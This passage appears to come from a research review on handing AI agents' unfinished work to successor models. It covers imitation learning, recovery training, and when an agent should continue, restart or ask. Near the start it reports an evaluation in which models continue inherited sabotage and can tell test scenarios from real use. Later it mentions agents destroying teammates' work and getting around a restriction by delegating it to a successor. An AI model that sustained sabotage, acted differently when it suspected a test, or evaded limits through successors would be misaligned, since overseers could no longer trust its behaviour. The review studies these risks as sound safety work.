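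AISI similarly defends its evaluation by arguing that when several models share research work, one could inherit another's run and should then identify and correct any misconduct in it. In its comments on Mythos 5, AISI adds that a model might itself slip into misconduct, for example when small lapses grow into larger ones, and that a tendency to continue would make such misconduct last longer. AISI says models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it, but that this link remains unclear.

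Models may also behave well because they suspect a test. In the continuation evaluation, Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 1.3% of cases. But when asked to tell real sessions from imitations made for AISI's other sabotage test, it picked the real one 84% of the time. All the tested models could reliably tell the sabotage scenarios from real use when asked, partly because the stakes in the scenarios were higher.

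In a real handoff, the successor may also be told that another agent did the earlier work, whereas AISI's evaluation presented the sabotage as the model's own. When Ganz and colleagues told a coding agent that a different model had written the log, its results improved slightly, though possibly by chance. Giving a model the same sabotaged run with and without a statement that another agent produced it would show whether the model corrects another agent's misconduct more readily than its own.

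## Training agents on states reached by another model

An agent could learn to handle inherited work by practising on it, but common training methods give it little chance to do so. Developers often train a language-model agent to imitate complete runs by a stronger model, and those runs include only states that the stronger model reached itself. Several newer methods start the practice partway through a run, and they differ in who did the earlier work and whether it was going well.

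### Why one mistake leads to more

In *imitation learning*, a learner uses recordings of an expert to learn to choose the action the expert chose in each state. The simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem and ignores that the learner's own actions determine which state comes next. After a mistake, the learner may reach a state that none of the recordings contain, where it is more likely to make another.

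Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps and ε the average probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice in states the expert visits. If each step costs at most 1, then

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

Suppose a task has 50 steps, the expert never errs, and the learner errs 1% of the time in familiar states but gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The probability that it has made a mistake by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to about 11 wrong steps on average over the whole task. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the average would be 0.5. For a task of 100 steps, the average is about 37 wrong steps, compared with 1 if mistakes had no later effect. A longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first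 mistake and leaves more steps to get wrong afterwards.

The bound is loose here, since it allows 25 wrong steps in the shorter task and 100 in the longer one. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

### Asking the expert about the learner's states

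Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on recordings of the expert and then attempts the task itself. The expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the learner visits. The program adds these answers to the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats. The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, when the learner would otherwise reach states that a better learner would never reach.

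If the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the states *the learner* visits, its cost satisfies a better bound:

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + uTε.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course in three steps, the bound is 3 × 50 × 0.01 = 1.5 for the 50-step task and 3 for the 100-step task, so the bound grows only in proportion to the task's length.

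This improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u is about as large as T and the bound grows with the square of T again. DAgger also needs an expert who will say what to do in any state the learner reaches, and a learner that can fit those answers well. The theorem that DAgger finds such a learner assumes, among other things, that the loss (the measure of error) is strongly convex, which means it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss does not have this shape as a function of its weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models.

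Plain imitation may also work better than the square of T suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the learner's shortfall from the expert can grow in proportion to T if the learner trains with log loss, the usual loss for language models, and uses the same parameters at every step. The proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that the expert always acts the same way in a given state. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. For such experts, Foster and colleagues found that growth with the square of T is unavoidable in the worst case unless a condition similar to recoverability holds.

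Their result covers only tasks that the learner starts itself, not those it takes over.

### An expert that finishes the student's run

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, adapted DAgger to coding agents. A coding agent's state includes its whole conversation, so both its messages and its edits can lead it away from the states in its training data. On ten tasks, they measured how much runs by student models differed from runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert the students were trained to imitate. The difference shrank slightly over the first ten turns, rose sharply until about turn 30 and then kept growing.

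To make one *on-policy expert correction*, the software picks a random turn between 0 and 30. The student works on repairing a program until that turn, when the expert takes over for the rest of the run. The software rewrites the earlier conversation in the expert's usual format but doesn't tell the expert that another model produced it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, which the expert then found and fixed.

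The researchers keep a run only if the repaired program passes all its tests, and they discard it if the student finished before the switch. They then train the student on the expert's part of each run. The student's part stays in the text as context, but they mask it from the training loss so the student doesn't learn to repeat it.

DAgger collects one expert action at each state, and a single action is hard to test. If the expert finishes the run instead, the result can be tested. However, DAgger's theoretical guarantee then no longer applies, because only the beginning of each run comes from the student.

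The method improved on plain imitation by a relative 14% for a student with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. The 13% comes from comparing two versions of the larger student, each trained on about 2,000 runs. The version trained on an even mixture of corrections and complete expert runs solved 23 more of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified than the version trained on expert runs alone, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. Mixtures also worked better than corrections alone.

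| Further training of the 32-billion-parameter student | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same 2,961 runs, with the student's part unmasked | 31.8% |
| The same mixture, with repetitive runs left in | 36.4% |

With 500 issues, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The effect of masking is clearer. Without masking, the larger student also trained on its own part of the runs and lost almost all of the benefit, though masking made no difference for the smaller student.

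Some runs that passed the tests contained long loops in which an agent read the same files again and again. The researchers removed any run with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. This affected only about 4% of the larger student's runs and 8% of the smaller one's, but leaving them in lowered the larger student's score by 3.6 points. The smaller student's score on SWE-bench Lite, another set of issues, fell from 17% to 11%.

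The best time for the expert to take over is less clear. Switching in the first six turns gave 31.0% and switching after turn 15 gave 32.6%, a difference of eight issues. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) tested a similar choice with agents that operate programs through the screen. Spreading takeover points over turns 1 to 20 gave a score of 45.7, while narrower ranges gave 41.0 to 43.2. The wider range also produced more training data, which probably explains part of its advantage.

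In *VH-GPO* (2026), the teacher also hands the task back to the student. After the teacher rescues a student's run, the program restores states along the rescue and lets the student try to finish from each. It picks the earliest state from which the student succeeds, then confirms the choice with fresh attempts. The final run contains the student's beginning, the teacher's steps up to that state, and the student's ending. The student therefore practises taking over from the teacher in a state from which the program has shown it can finish.

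### Advice at every turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method. At each turn, a weighted random choice decides whether the student or the teacher acts. The teacher acts often in early rounds and progressively less in later ones. Whoever acts, the student trains on the action the teacher would have taken. In a second version, the student begins and the teacher finishes, as in the expert corrections, but the student still trains on the teacher's answers to the student's early states, whereas Lauffer and colleagues use those states only as context.

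The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a larger Qwen3 coding model. This table gives the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified issues that the models solved. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, a model attempts the same task several times and learns to do more of what it did in the attempts that scored above average. In on-policy distillation, the student works alone and learns to match the probabilities the teacher would assign to each word.

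| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitating the teacher's complete runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student begins, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher alternate at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The GRPO students trained on only 293 tasks, compared with 2,338 available to the others, so their low scores are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The alternating version scored 3.6 to 3.9 points higher than distillation. That lead is less than two standard errors for either student, but it is nearly the same size in both. The second version leads by about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

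Li and colleagues provide better evidence that imitation leaves a student unprepared for the states it reaches itself. They measured how far the smaller student's word probabilities differed from the teacher's in those states. With plain imitation, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.13 as training continued. With either DAgger version, it stayed near 0.10.

Distillation had a different weakness. A weak student working alone quickly reached states it could not recover from, so the teacher spent much of its effort commenting on runs that could no longer succeed. Early in training, the students that the teacher helped during the run solved 20 of 100 issues, while the distilled student solved 13.

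### Restoring failed attempts

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the student's failures. The student, an agent based on the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, carries out tasks by typing commands into a Linux terminal. During data collection it worked inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire state can be saved. When an attempt ended, the software saved this state before running the tests, so the tests could not change what the next agent inherited.

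If the attempt failed, the software restored the saved machine and gave it to a stronger teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The teacher received the task and the student's full history, and was told that the attempt had failed but not which tests had failed. It was instructed to sort what it had inherited into trusted, partly trusted, broken and harmful, and to work out again from the original request what the task required. It then had to find the cause of the failure with a new test of its own, because the student's tests might be based on the student's misunderstanding, and decide what to keep, repair, set aside or discard.

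The researchers kept recoveries that passed the tests, then removed any that contained badly formed commands, broke task rules or looped pointlessly. This left about 10,000, of which they used 6,000 to train the student on the teacher's words. The student saw only a short message in place of the teacher's detailed instructions. The message said that the student's previous attempt had failed, that the environment had not been reset, and that the student should repair incorrect changes and preserve useful progress.

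In the next stage, the agent learned from its own recoveries. It attempted each new task 16 times, and the software saved the final state of one failed attempt. The agent later made 16 attempts to recover from that state, and GRPO reinforced what the successful attempts had in common. This stage matters because the agent's mistakes change as it improves, which makes recordings of its old mistakes less relevant. The software therefore used the newest failures first.

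On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, the original model solved 20.2%. Training on the teacher's recoveries raised this to 25.8%. Adding ordinary GRPO gave 28.0%, and adding recovery practice as well gave 34.8%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the gain from recovery practice is about six tasks.

The agent also got better at tasks that involve no recovery from a damaged environment. Its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 73.3% to 93.3%, so some of the improvement on terminal tasks may come from better general problem solving. To measure recovery more directly, Xie and colleagues had a language model judge whether agents overcame the errors they made during the benchmark, and people checked its judgements. The agent with recovery practice recovered from a larger share of errors than the one with ordinary GRPO for all five types of error. It still recovered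 from at most 32% of errors in planning, implementation, checking and resource use, but from a larger share of mistaken commands.

### Practising on one's own wrong turns

Mathematical reasoning offers a simpler version of the same idea, because a half-finished solution is only text. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) worked with problems that a small model almost always solved. A model trained with GRPO learns little from such problems. If it succeeds 95% of the time, about 44% of groups of 16 attempts will be entirely correct (0.95¹⁶), and in those groups no attempt scores above the average.

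Kim and colleagues took one of the model's rare wrong solutions to each problem and cut it off at a point from which the model succeeded about half the time. They then trained the model to continue from these misleading beginnings, which raised its average score on five mathematics tests from 40.6% to 44.5%. The score was 40.7% after ordinary training on the same problems and 44.0% after training on an equal number of new, harder problems.

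The trained model recovered from wrong beginnings better than models with ordinary training did, but it benefited slightly less from correct ones because it departed from them more often. This suggests that training an agent to reject bad work can make it worse at keeping good work when it takes over a task.

Other methods apply the same principle to different mistakes. *Self-ReSET* (2026) stores the early parts of a model's reasoning that were leading to an unsafe answer and trains the model to continue from them safely. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) restores the environment to the point where an agent went wrong and gives it a written hint on how to recover. It then deletes the hint from the training data, so the agent learns to recover without one. If the original plan was at fault, the method returns to the start of the task instead.

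### Starting from part of a correct solution

A model also learns nothing from a problem it almost never solves, because all its attempts fail and none is better than average. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this with PrefixRL, which starts the model partway through a solution known to be correct.

If a solution needs ten key steps and the model finds each with probability 20%, it will solve the problem about once in ten million attempts. If the prefix supplies the first eight steps, the chance rises to 4%, and a group of 64 attempts has a 93% chance of at least one success. Real solutions are less regular. In the problems that the researchers examined, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a decisive idea, and then jumped.

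They chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all of 512 attempts, and had the model keep trying until it found one correct solution to each. They cut every solution at three random points, between 40% and 80% of the way through. The model trained on the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems together with the 1,000 originals. PrefixRL looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ E[reward of π on a prefixed problem] + Σ E[reward of π on an original problem],

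where the first sum runs over the prefixed problems and the second over the originals. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The model learns only from the words it writes itself. The supplied prefix contributes no gradient, so training can improve what the model writes after the prefix but can't push the model to imitate it. The alternative is to train directly on the correct solutions. In the researchers' tests, this made the model's choice of words far less varied, and the model then explored less during reinforcement learning.

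*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) instead trains on both the beginning of a solution and the rest, because a model facing the original problem has to produce the beginning too. The probability of a whole solution is the probability of its beginning multiplied by the probability of the rest given that beginning, and PrefixRL's prefixed problems train only the second factor. This is less of a drawback for a successor, since someone else has already written the beginning.

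### What the consistency theorem promises

Adding prefixed problems changes what the model is rewarded for, which could in principle make it worse at solving the original problems. Setlur and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen at the optimum if every solution that supplies a prefix is correct and some single policy that the model could represent produces all of those solutions with certainty.

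That policy, μ, scores 1 on each of the 1,000 original problems. It also scores 1 on each of the 3,000 prefixed problems, because it carries on with the solution it would have written anyway. Its total of 4,000 is the highest possible. Any other policy that maximises the objective must also total 4,000, so it must score 1 on every original problem.

The theorem therefore implies that the best policy for the mixed problems is also a best policy for the originals. It doesn't guarantee that a model partway through training will improve on both at the same rate. It also doesn't cover prefixes from failed attempts, since the argument holds only for prefixes that μ wrote on its way to a correct answer.

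A second theorem concerns speed. It bounds the remaining gap to the best policy by the sum of two terms, of which the first is proportional to

√(KL(μ‖π₀)/T).

T is now the number of training updates, and KL(μ‖π₀) measures how unlikely the supplied solutions are for the original model π₀. If the researchers found each solution within R attempts, KL(μ‖π₀) grows only with the logarithm of R, so even very rare solutions are practical to use. The second term shrinks as the model makes more attempts per update. In the worst case, ordinary reinforcement learning needs exponentially many attempts. PrefixRL avoids this because it can learn the last steps of a solution first and work backwards.

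### From prefixed problems to whole ones

The strongest alternative to PrefixRL was to imitate the correct solutions first and then use ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. With equal computation, its final accuracy on the original training problems was about 45 percentage points higher with Llama and 30 points higher with Qwen3-4B. Llama's score on AIME 2025, which was not part of the training, rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

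The model also improved on the original problems when it trained only on prefixed ones, which Setlur and colleagues call *back-generalization*. Accuracy rose first on problems with prefixes about as long as those in training, then on problems with shorter prefixes, and eventually on problems with no prefix. When all the training prefixes were very long, accuracy on the original problems took many more updates to improve. The two theorems don't explain this transfer, which depends on the network using the same weights in every state.

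PrefixRL can teach a model to abandon an inherited approach that rarely works, at least if the model can find a better one. In one problem, more than half of the prefixes referred to the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in close to 90% of its continuations. This share fell steadily during training, while a different theorem that had appeared in fewer than 2% became more common. The same shift occurred when the model attempted the problem from the beginning.

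The prefix's relevance to the task also mattered. In another experiment, the prefix was a different problem with its full solution. When the two problems shared a strategy, the model learned to solve the training problem within four attempts 63% of the time, and also solved the prefix problem 60% of the time. Ordinary training on the training problem alone reached 18%. When the problems were unrelated, the prefix brought no such benefit.

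Llama improved about as much when Qwen had written the prefixes, so it can evidently learn by continuing another model's work when that work is correct. But Setlur and colleagues wanted to improve performance from the usual starting point, and measured that. A successor instead needs what it learned from the states it practised on to carry over to states left by an unfamiliar predecessor.

### Whose work the model practises on

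These methods give the model being trained quite different kinds of inherited work.

| Method | Who did the earlier work | Condition of that work | Who continues it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lauffer and colleagues | The student | Sound or faulty | A stronger teacher |
| Xie and colleagues, first stage | The student | Failed | A stronger teacher |
| Xie and colleagues, second stage | The student | Failed | The student |
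| Kim and colleagues | The student | Heading for a wrong answer | The student |
| Setlur and colleagues | The student or another model | Part of a correct solution | The student |

In the first two rows, the teacher takes over another model's faulty work, but training doesn't change the teacher. The student learns what to do after the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. In PrefixRL, the student may continue another model's work, but only work that led to a correct answer. None of these methods directly trains a model to rescue another model's degraded work.

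Learning to recover from its own mistakes may still help an agent deal with other models' mistakes, since skills such as checking inherited files apply to both. But Xie and colleagues criticise an earlier system, TermiGen, for training on errors that its designers inserted by hand, because these may differ from the errors an agent really makes. By the same reasoning, an agent that has practised only on its own errors may be poorly prepared for a predecessor's. Among simulated robots, practising from states reached by several other agents did help agents take over from unfamiliar ones, though the practice states came from the other agents' better runs.

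Jiao, Singhal and colleagues came closer in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) by having a "senior" model and a weaker "junior" write each solution to a mathematics problem together. A coin toss decided which model wrote each word. The reward was based on their joint text, but only the senior learned, and only from its own words. The researchers switched control between words rather than sentences because a model could learn to avoid switches at the end of a sentence by never ending one.

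They then tested the senior with the two models taking turns one reasoning step at a time. With four attempts per problem, it kept 99.8% of the score it achieved alone, while a senior with ordinary GRPO training kept 94.3%. The two seniors did about equally well alone, so the first senior's training reduced the drop in score from handoffs without an obvious loss of ability.

However, the junior was closely related to the senior, as it was a frozen copy of the senior from before training. Nobody selected solutions in which the junior had made mistakes. The senior could also succeed by writing steps that the junior could easily continue, which would not necessarily make the senior better at continuing the junior's work. Jiao and colleagues note that success could come from correcting errors, dividing the work or partly independent reasoning.

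Ganz and colleagues argue that developers should treat a handoff as a problem of its own, separate from the choice of which model to use next. Their experiments changed only what the successor received, not how it was trained. The second stage of ReTerm could be adapted to train the successor as well, by filling the store of failed states with those of several other models. The store would also need states in which the earlier work was sound, as in a fair test of inherited repairs, and the opening message could no longer state that the previous attempt had failed.

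## Whether to continue, repair, restart or ask

An agent that takes over a task has to decide what to do with the work it inherits. It can continue from the present state, repair faults in the earlier work before continuing, return to a checkpoint (a saved earlier state), or restart from the beginning. It can also ask someone, or stop and report the state of the task.

Continuing wastes effort if the predecessor chose the wrong approach. Repair works only if the successor can find the fault, and the successor can return to a checkpoint only if somebody saved one before the mistake. Restarting is rarely practical with an old codebase, and it is dangerous once a payment has gone out. Asking takes a person's time, and there may be nobody to answer before a deadline. Stopping can also do harm, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave both the old and new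 systems unusable.

### Comparing success and cost

If failure costs nothing beyond the money spent on the attempt, the successor can compare its options by their expected value,

p × V − C,

where p is the option's chance of success, V is what success is worth and C is what the option costs. Suppose restarting (r) is more likely to succeed than continuing (c). Restarting is then the better choice if

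V > (C_r − C_c)/(p_r − p_c).

In Ganz and colleagues' coding experiments, restarting with the Claude models solved more issues than continuing from the full log (79.2% against 69.2%) and cost less ($0.90 against $1.61 per issue), so it was the better choice whatever a solved issue is worth. With the GPT models, restarting solved 83.7% at $0.51 per issue, and continuing solved 67.5% at $0.36. Restarting is therefore better with these models if a solved issue is worth more than about $0.93 ($0.15/0.162). If a solved issue is worth $5, restarting is better by about $0.66 per issue.

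The same averages give break-even values for other alternatives. This table shows how much a solved issue must be worth before restarting with the stronger model is the better choice.

| Alternative to restarting | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with the full log | Any value | $0.93 |
| Continue with the weaker model's summary | $2.03 | $1.61 |
| Keep the edits but drop the log | $1.32 | $0.25 |
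| Let the weaker model finish | $2.70 | $1.80 |

The $0.25 figure is very rough because it depends on a cost difference of one cent. But in all eight comparisons, restarting is the better choice for anyone who values a solved issue at more than $3, and most software repairs are worth more than that.

These are averages, and a successor that can see how far a particular repair has got may have good reason to use a different p. About a third of the interrupted repairs in KC and Budathoki's study already passed the hidden tests, so restarting those would have put finished repairs at risk. The restarts above also brought in a stronger model. In *Continue or Restart?*, where restarts used the same model, continuing was usually better.

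### Losses that fall on other people

A failed repair in these experiments harmed nobody, but in the invoice example, an agent that restarts might pay the same bill twice. If the bill is $2,000 and the chance of a second payment is 1%, restarting adds an expected cost of $20, far more than any saving on the model's running costs.

The successor can in principle subtract such a loss like any other, but it may not know the probability or even that the loss is possible, and the loss may fall on someone who never agreed to the risk. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test task of this kind. An agent takes over a security clean-up in a shared code repository and has to remove leaked passwords from the project's entire history. Several teammates' unfinished work survives only as saved changes that no branch points to. The last step in removing the passwords deletes all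 such changes, so an agent that removes the passwords first permanently destroys its teammates' work. An agent that first puts the work back on a branch can save it and still remove the passwords.

The task forbids restarting from a fresh copy of the repository, which would normally lose the teammates' work too, because git leaves uncommitted changes out of a copy. If V counted only the removal of the passwords, the rule would not penalize either mistake. It is safer to apply the rule only to options that destroy nothing another person might need, unless that person has agreed to the loss.

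### Returning to a checkpoint

A checkpoint lets an agent undo a mistake without losing the work that came before it. Zhuang and colleagues' software saves the conversation and the files in the agent's workspace each time the model makes a decision. When the agent decides it is stuck, it can pick an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The software restores the conversation and files together, then adds the note.

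The researchers tested it on 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden, ordered checklist. After each submission, the agent learned only the first item it had failed, and a run ended after five consecutive failures on the same item. This table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
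| Return to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a program that reads astronomical images, then catalogue a set of files. Six were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. The agent that continued working repaired the program but ran the cataloguing tool with a wrong setting. This overwrote the six files, and the agent could not recreate their exact contents. The agent that restarted got the files back each time but lost its repairs, and failed in all 26 new attempts. The third agent returned to the moment before it ran the tool, kept the repairs and finished the task.

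Another experiment comes closer to a handoff. The researchers took 50 failed runs and made two identical copies of each final state. GPT-5.4 recovered in 8% of cases when it could only continue and in 30% when it could also go back to a checkpoint. Because both attempts began from the same state, differences between the tasks can't explain the gap.

Restoring only half of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the software restored the conversation to an earlier point but not the files, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of tasks, compared with 62.2% when it simply continued. A successor is in a similar position if its handoff record describes an earlier version of the files than the one it received.

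The tasks probably favour returning to a checkpoint, since the researchers chose ones in which doing steps in the wrong order causes a failure. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks were not built this way, returning to a checkpoint succeeded in 83.1% of cases, continuing in 78.7% and restarting in 70.8%. The difference between the first two is about four tasks. The researchers also set no limit on steps or tokens, so these success rates don't show which strategy is most efficient.

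The software restores only files in the workspace, so it can't recall an email or undo a change to an outside service. A successor can use checkpoints only if its predecessor saved them, and it may not know which ones came before the mistake. In these tests, the agent learned from the checklist that something was wrong, but real work often comes with no such warning.

### Errors that agents correct unaided

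When a successor has just made an error, it may be best for it to wait before asking for help, and for a person supervising it to wait before stepping in. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs by agents that used websites and desktop programs. Language models identified the errors, and people checked every one. The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors without help, typically within two or three steps, though some corrections took up to 78. They corrected 54.8% of errors in the desktop tasks and 32.8% in the web tasks.

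Agents completed 60.0% of tasks in which they corrected every error, 18.0% of those in which they corrected only some, and 20.6% of those in which they corrected none. Easy tasks make both correction and success more likely, so these figures don't show that correcting errors caused the success. Partial correction requires at least two errors, so the 18.0% figure excludes runs with only one.

Duan and colleagues also found that after correcting one error, agents corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. They suggest that agents reuse what they learned the first time. The difference may also arise because some types of error are easier to correct than others.

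To help decide when to step in, the researchers trained a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would correct it. Depending on the model, the program caught 59–75% of the errors that persisted, and about 70% of its warnings were right. The researchers did not test whether stepping in after a warning improved the outcome.

Inherited errors are probably harder to recover from than the errors in this study, because the successor receives only those its predecessor didn't correct. Most recoveries in the study happened within 20 steps, which is a reason to investigate an error that has lasted that long instead of waiting. Waiting for a recovery also makes no sense when the next action can't be undone.

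### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec, a public document that OpenAI updated on 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Several of its general rules apply to inherited work. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should state its assumption or ask when a step is unclear, sensitive or costly. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays bills automatically asks first if the bank details have changed. A model should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. An agent that takes over a task can do this only if the handoff record keeps the two apart.

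A predecessor's decisions have no authority of their own under these rules. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions by source and gave earlier messages from a model or tool no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction granted it. It also told models not to let their own earlier messages change how they interpreted higher-ranking principles. A history of buying low-emission shares therefore gave the agents that took over Menon and colleagues' fund no reason to reinterpret the profit goal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the ranking fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

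The ranking depends on where text appears. Ordinary text in a user's message counts as an instruction from the user, while quoted text doesn't. If software pastes an earlier model's notes into the user's message without marking them as a quotation, that model's guesses get the user's authority.

In October, OpenAI changed its rules to let users explicitly override the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects. Previously nobody could override it, and Mowshowitz regrets the change. A model must still treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. It also may not get round a restriction by delegating, so an agent that isn't allowed to send a summary to a vendor can't leave a note telling its successor to send it.

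These rules don't require agents to ask about everything. OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. Rules are easier to check, but they may not cover the unusual situations that successors inherit.

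Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The bank example would be harder if the predecessor had written in the log that the user had approved the new details, but no message from the user confirmed it. The rules point towards asking the user, since the predecessor's word carries no authority and a payment is hard to recover. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use don't yet fully match the document.

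### Unexplained work and the cost of asking

The main reason to leave unexplained work alone is that the predecessor may have known something the successor doesn't. Suppose a successor finds a rented server that costs $40 a month and isn't in any record. It is 95% sure that nobody needs the server, but if somebody does, deleting it would destroy data worth $5,000. On average, deletion saves $38 in the first month (0.95 × $40) and loses $250 (0.05 × $5,000). Leaving the server on for a day while the successor asks around costs about $1.30.

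A successor has reason to fix the faults it inherits because they tend to stay, as they did in Pan and colleagues' code and in the drifted fund. If it leaves alone everything it can't explain, it will pass those faults on to the next successor. Some faults also do harm if they aren't fixed soon. If the predecessor scheduled a payment for tonight to an account that looks wrong, the successor should suspend it, if it has permission to, and then ask, because sending the payment might lose the money, while suspending it might only make it late.

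Asking is worthwhile if

r × q × L > A,

where q is the chance that the planned action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, r is the chance that the person asked would notice, and A is the cost of the interruption. With a 1% chance of losing $2,000 and a person who would notice nine times out of ten, a question is worth $18. If the person approves almost everything without reading and would notice only one time in twenty, it is worth $1, which may be less than the cost of the interruption.

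Each unnecessary question may make the necessary ones less useful. AI Guild Blue's design blog post *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) argues that people who have to approve every action soon stop reading the requests. It recommends that agents carry out reversible actions without asking and list the more important ones for someone to read later. Fixed rules would decide minor irreversible actions, and only major ones would wait for a person. OpenAI has built part of this into dots, its always-on agents. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users define in advance what a dot may do alone, and that a separate check runs before it acts.

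Automatic checks can be excessive too. In another of Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, a small model reviewed every action and blocked those it judged unsafe. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, while GPT-5.4 mini's rose slightly, from 33.7% to 36.2%. Some of the blocks were reasonable, such as one that stopped the agent from rewriting a reference file the task required it to leave alone. The success rate doesn't measure harm avoided outside the task, but many users would switch off a check that nearly halves the amount of finished work.

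## How to test whether training with handoffs works

Agents that practise on half-finished work often get better at recovering from mistakes, but in most of that practice the mistakes were their own. It is less clear whether such practice prepares them to take over from a predecessor they did not encounter in training.

### The closest existing experiment

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, studied agents that operate desktop programs through the screen. They collected 619 failed runs by six models, identified the decisive mistake in each, and repaired unrelated earlier mistakes so that each history contained only the decisive one. They then cut the runs at points up to 25 steps after that mistake, which produced 2,250 states from which an agent could take over.

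They then trained one of the six models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in two ways. Training on successful runs from ordinary starts raised its success on ordinary tasks from 9.2% to 13.8%, but it still recovered from only 0.35% of its own failed states. Training on recoveries raised its recovery rate by about 10 percentage points and its success on ordinary tasks to 24.5%. This is good evidence that models need training on recovery itself, although part of the gain may come from better general skill.

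The recovery-trained model also took over failed runs by Kimi-K3, a stronger model. It recovered from 14.9% of those 175 states, compared with 12.0% for Kimi-K3 itself, a difference of about five states. These results don't establish whose unfinished work an agent should practise on. The experiment proposed here would test that with coding agents.

### Three agents with equal practice

Researchers would take one coding model and train three versions of it with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The *ordinary-start* agent always begins from the original code. The *self-practice* agent sometimes begins from states from its own earlier runs, and the *mixed-practice* agent sometimes begins from states that several other models left.

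Xie and colleagues used ten groups of 16 attempts in each training update, with eight groups starting from ordinary starts and two from failed states. The two practice agents could use the same mixture, while the ordinary-start agent would start all ten groups from the original code. Attempts that begin midway are usually shorter, so researchers should match the agents on the amount of text they generate as well as the number of updates.

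With a fixed training budget, each run that starts from another agent's unfinished work replaces one that would have started from scratch. *LEAF* notes this effect in robot policies, which were trained on fewer successful demonstrations when failed runs were added to their data. The resources used to produce the other models' runs should be reported separately, because one set of recordings can be used for many agents.

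All three agents should learn only from the words they write themselves, as in PrefixRL. Software can rebuild an inherited state by replaying the run's earlier steps, as in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026).

The mixed-practice agent needs predecessors that work differently from one another, as Devstral and Gemma do. KC and Budathoki found that, on the same 75 issues, Devstral's runs had 3.4 times as many events as Gemma's. Devstral edited the program after a failed test in 40 runs, compared with 14 for Gemma. The practice states should mix sound and faulty work, and both practice agents should see the same neutral opening message, so that they don't learn to expect faults everywhere.

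Researchers should also train each version at least three times with different random numbers because, as with the simulated robots, a single agent of each kind could give a misleading result.

### Unfamiliar predecessors

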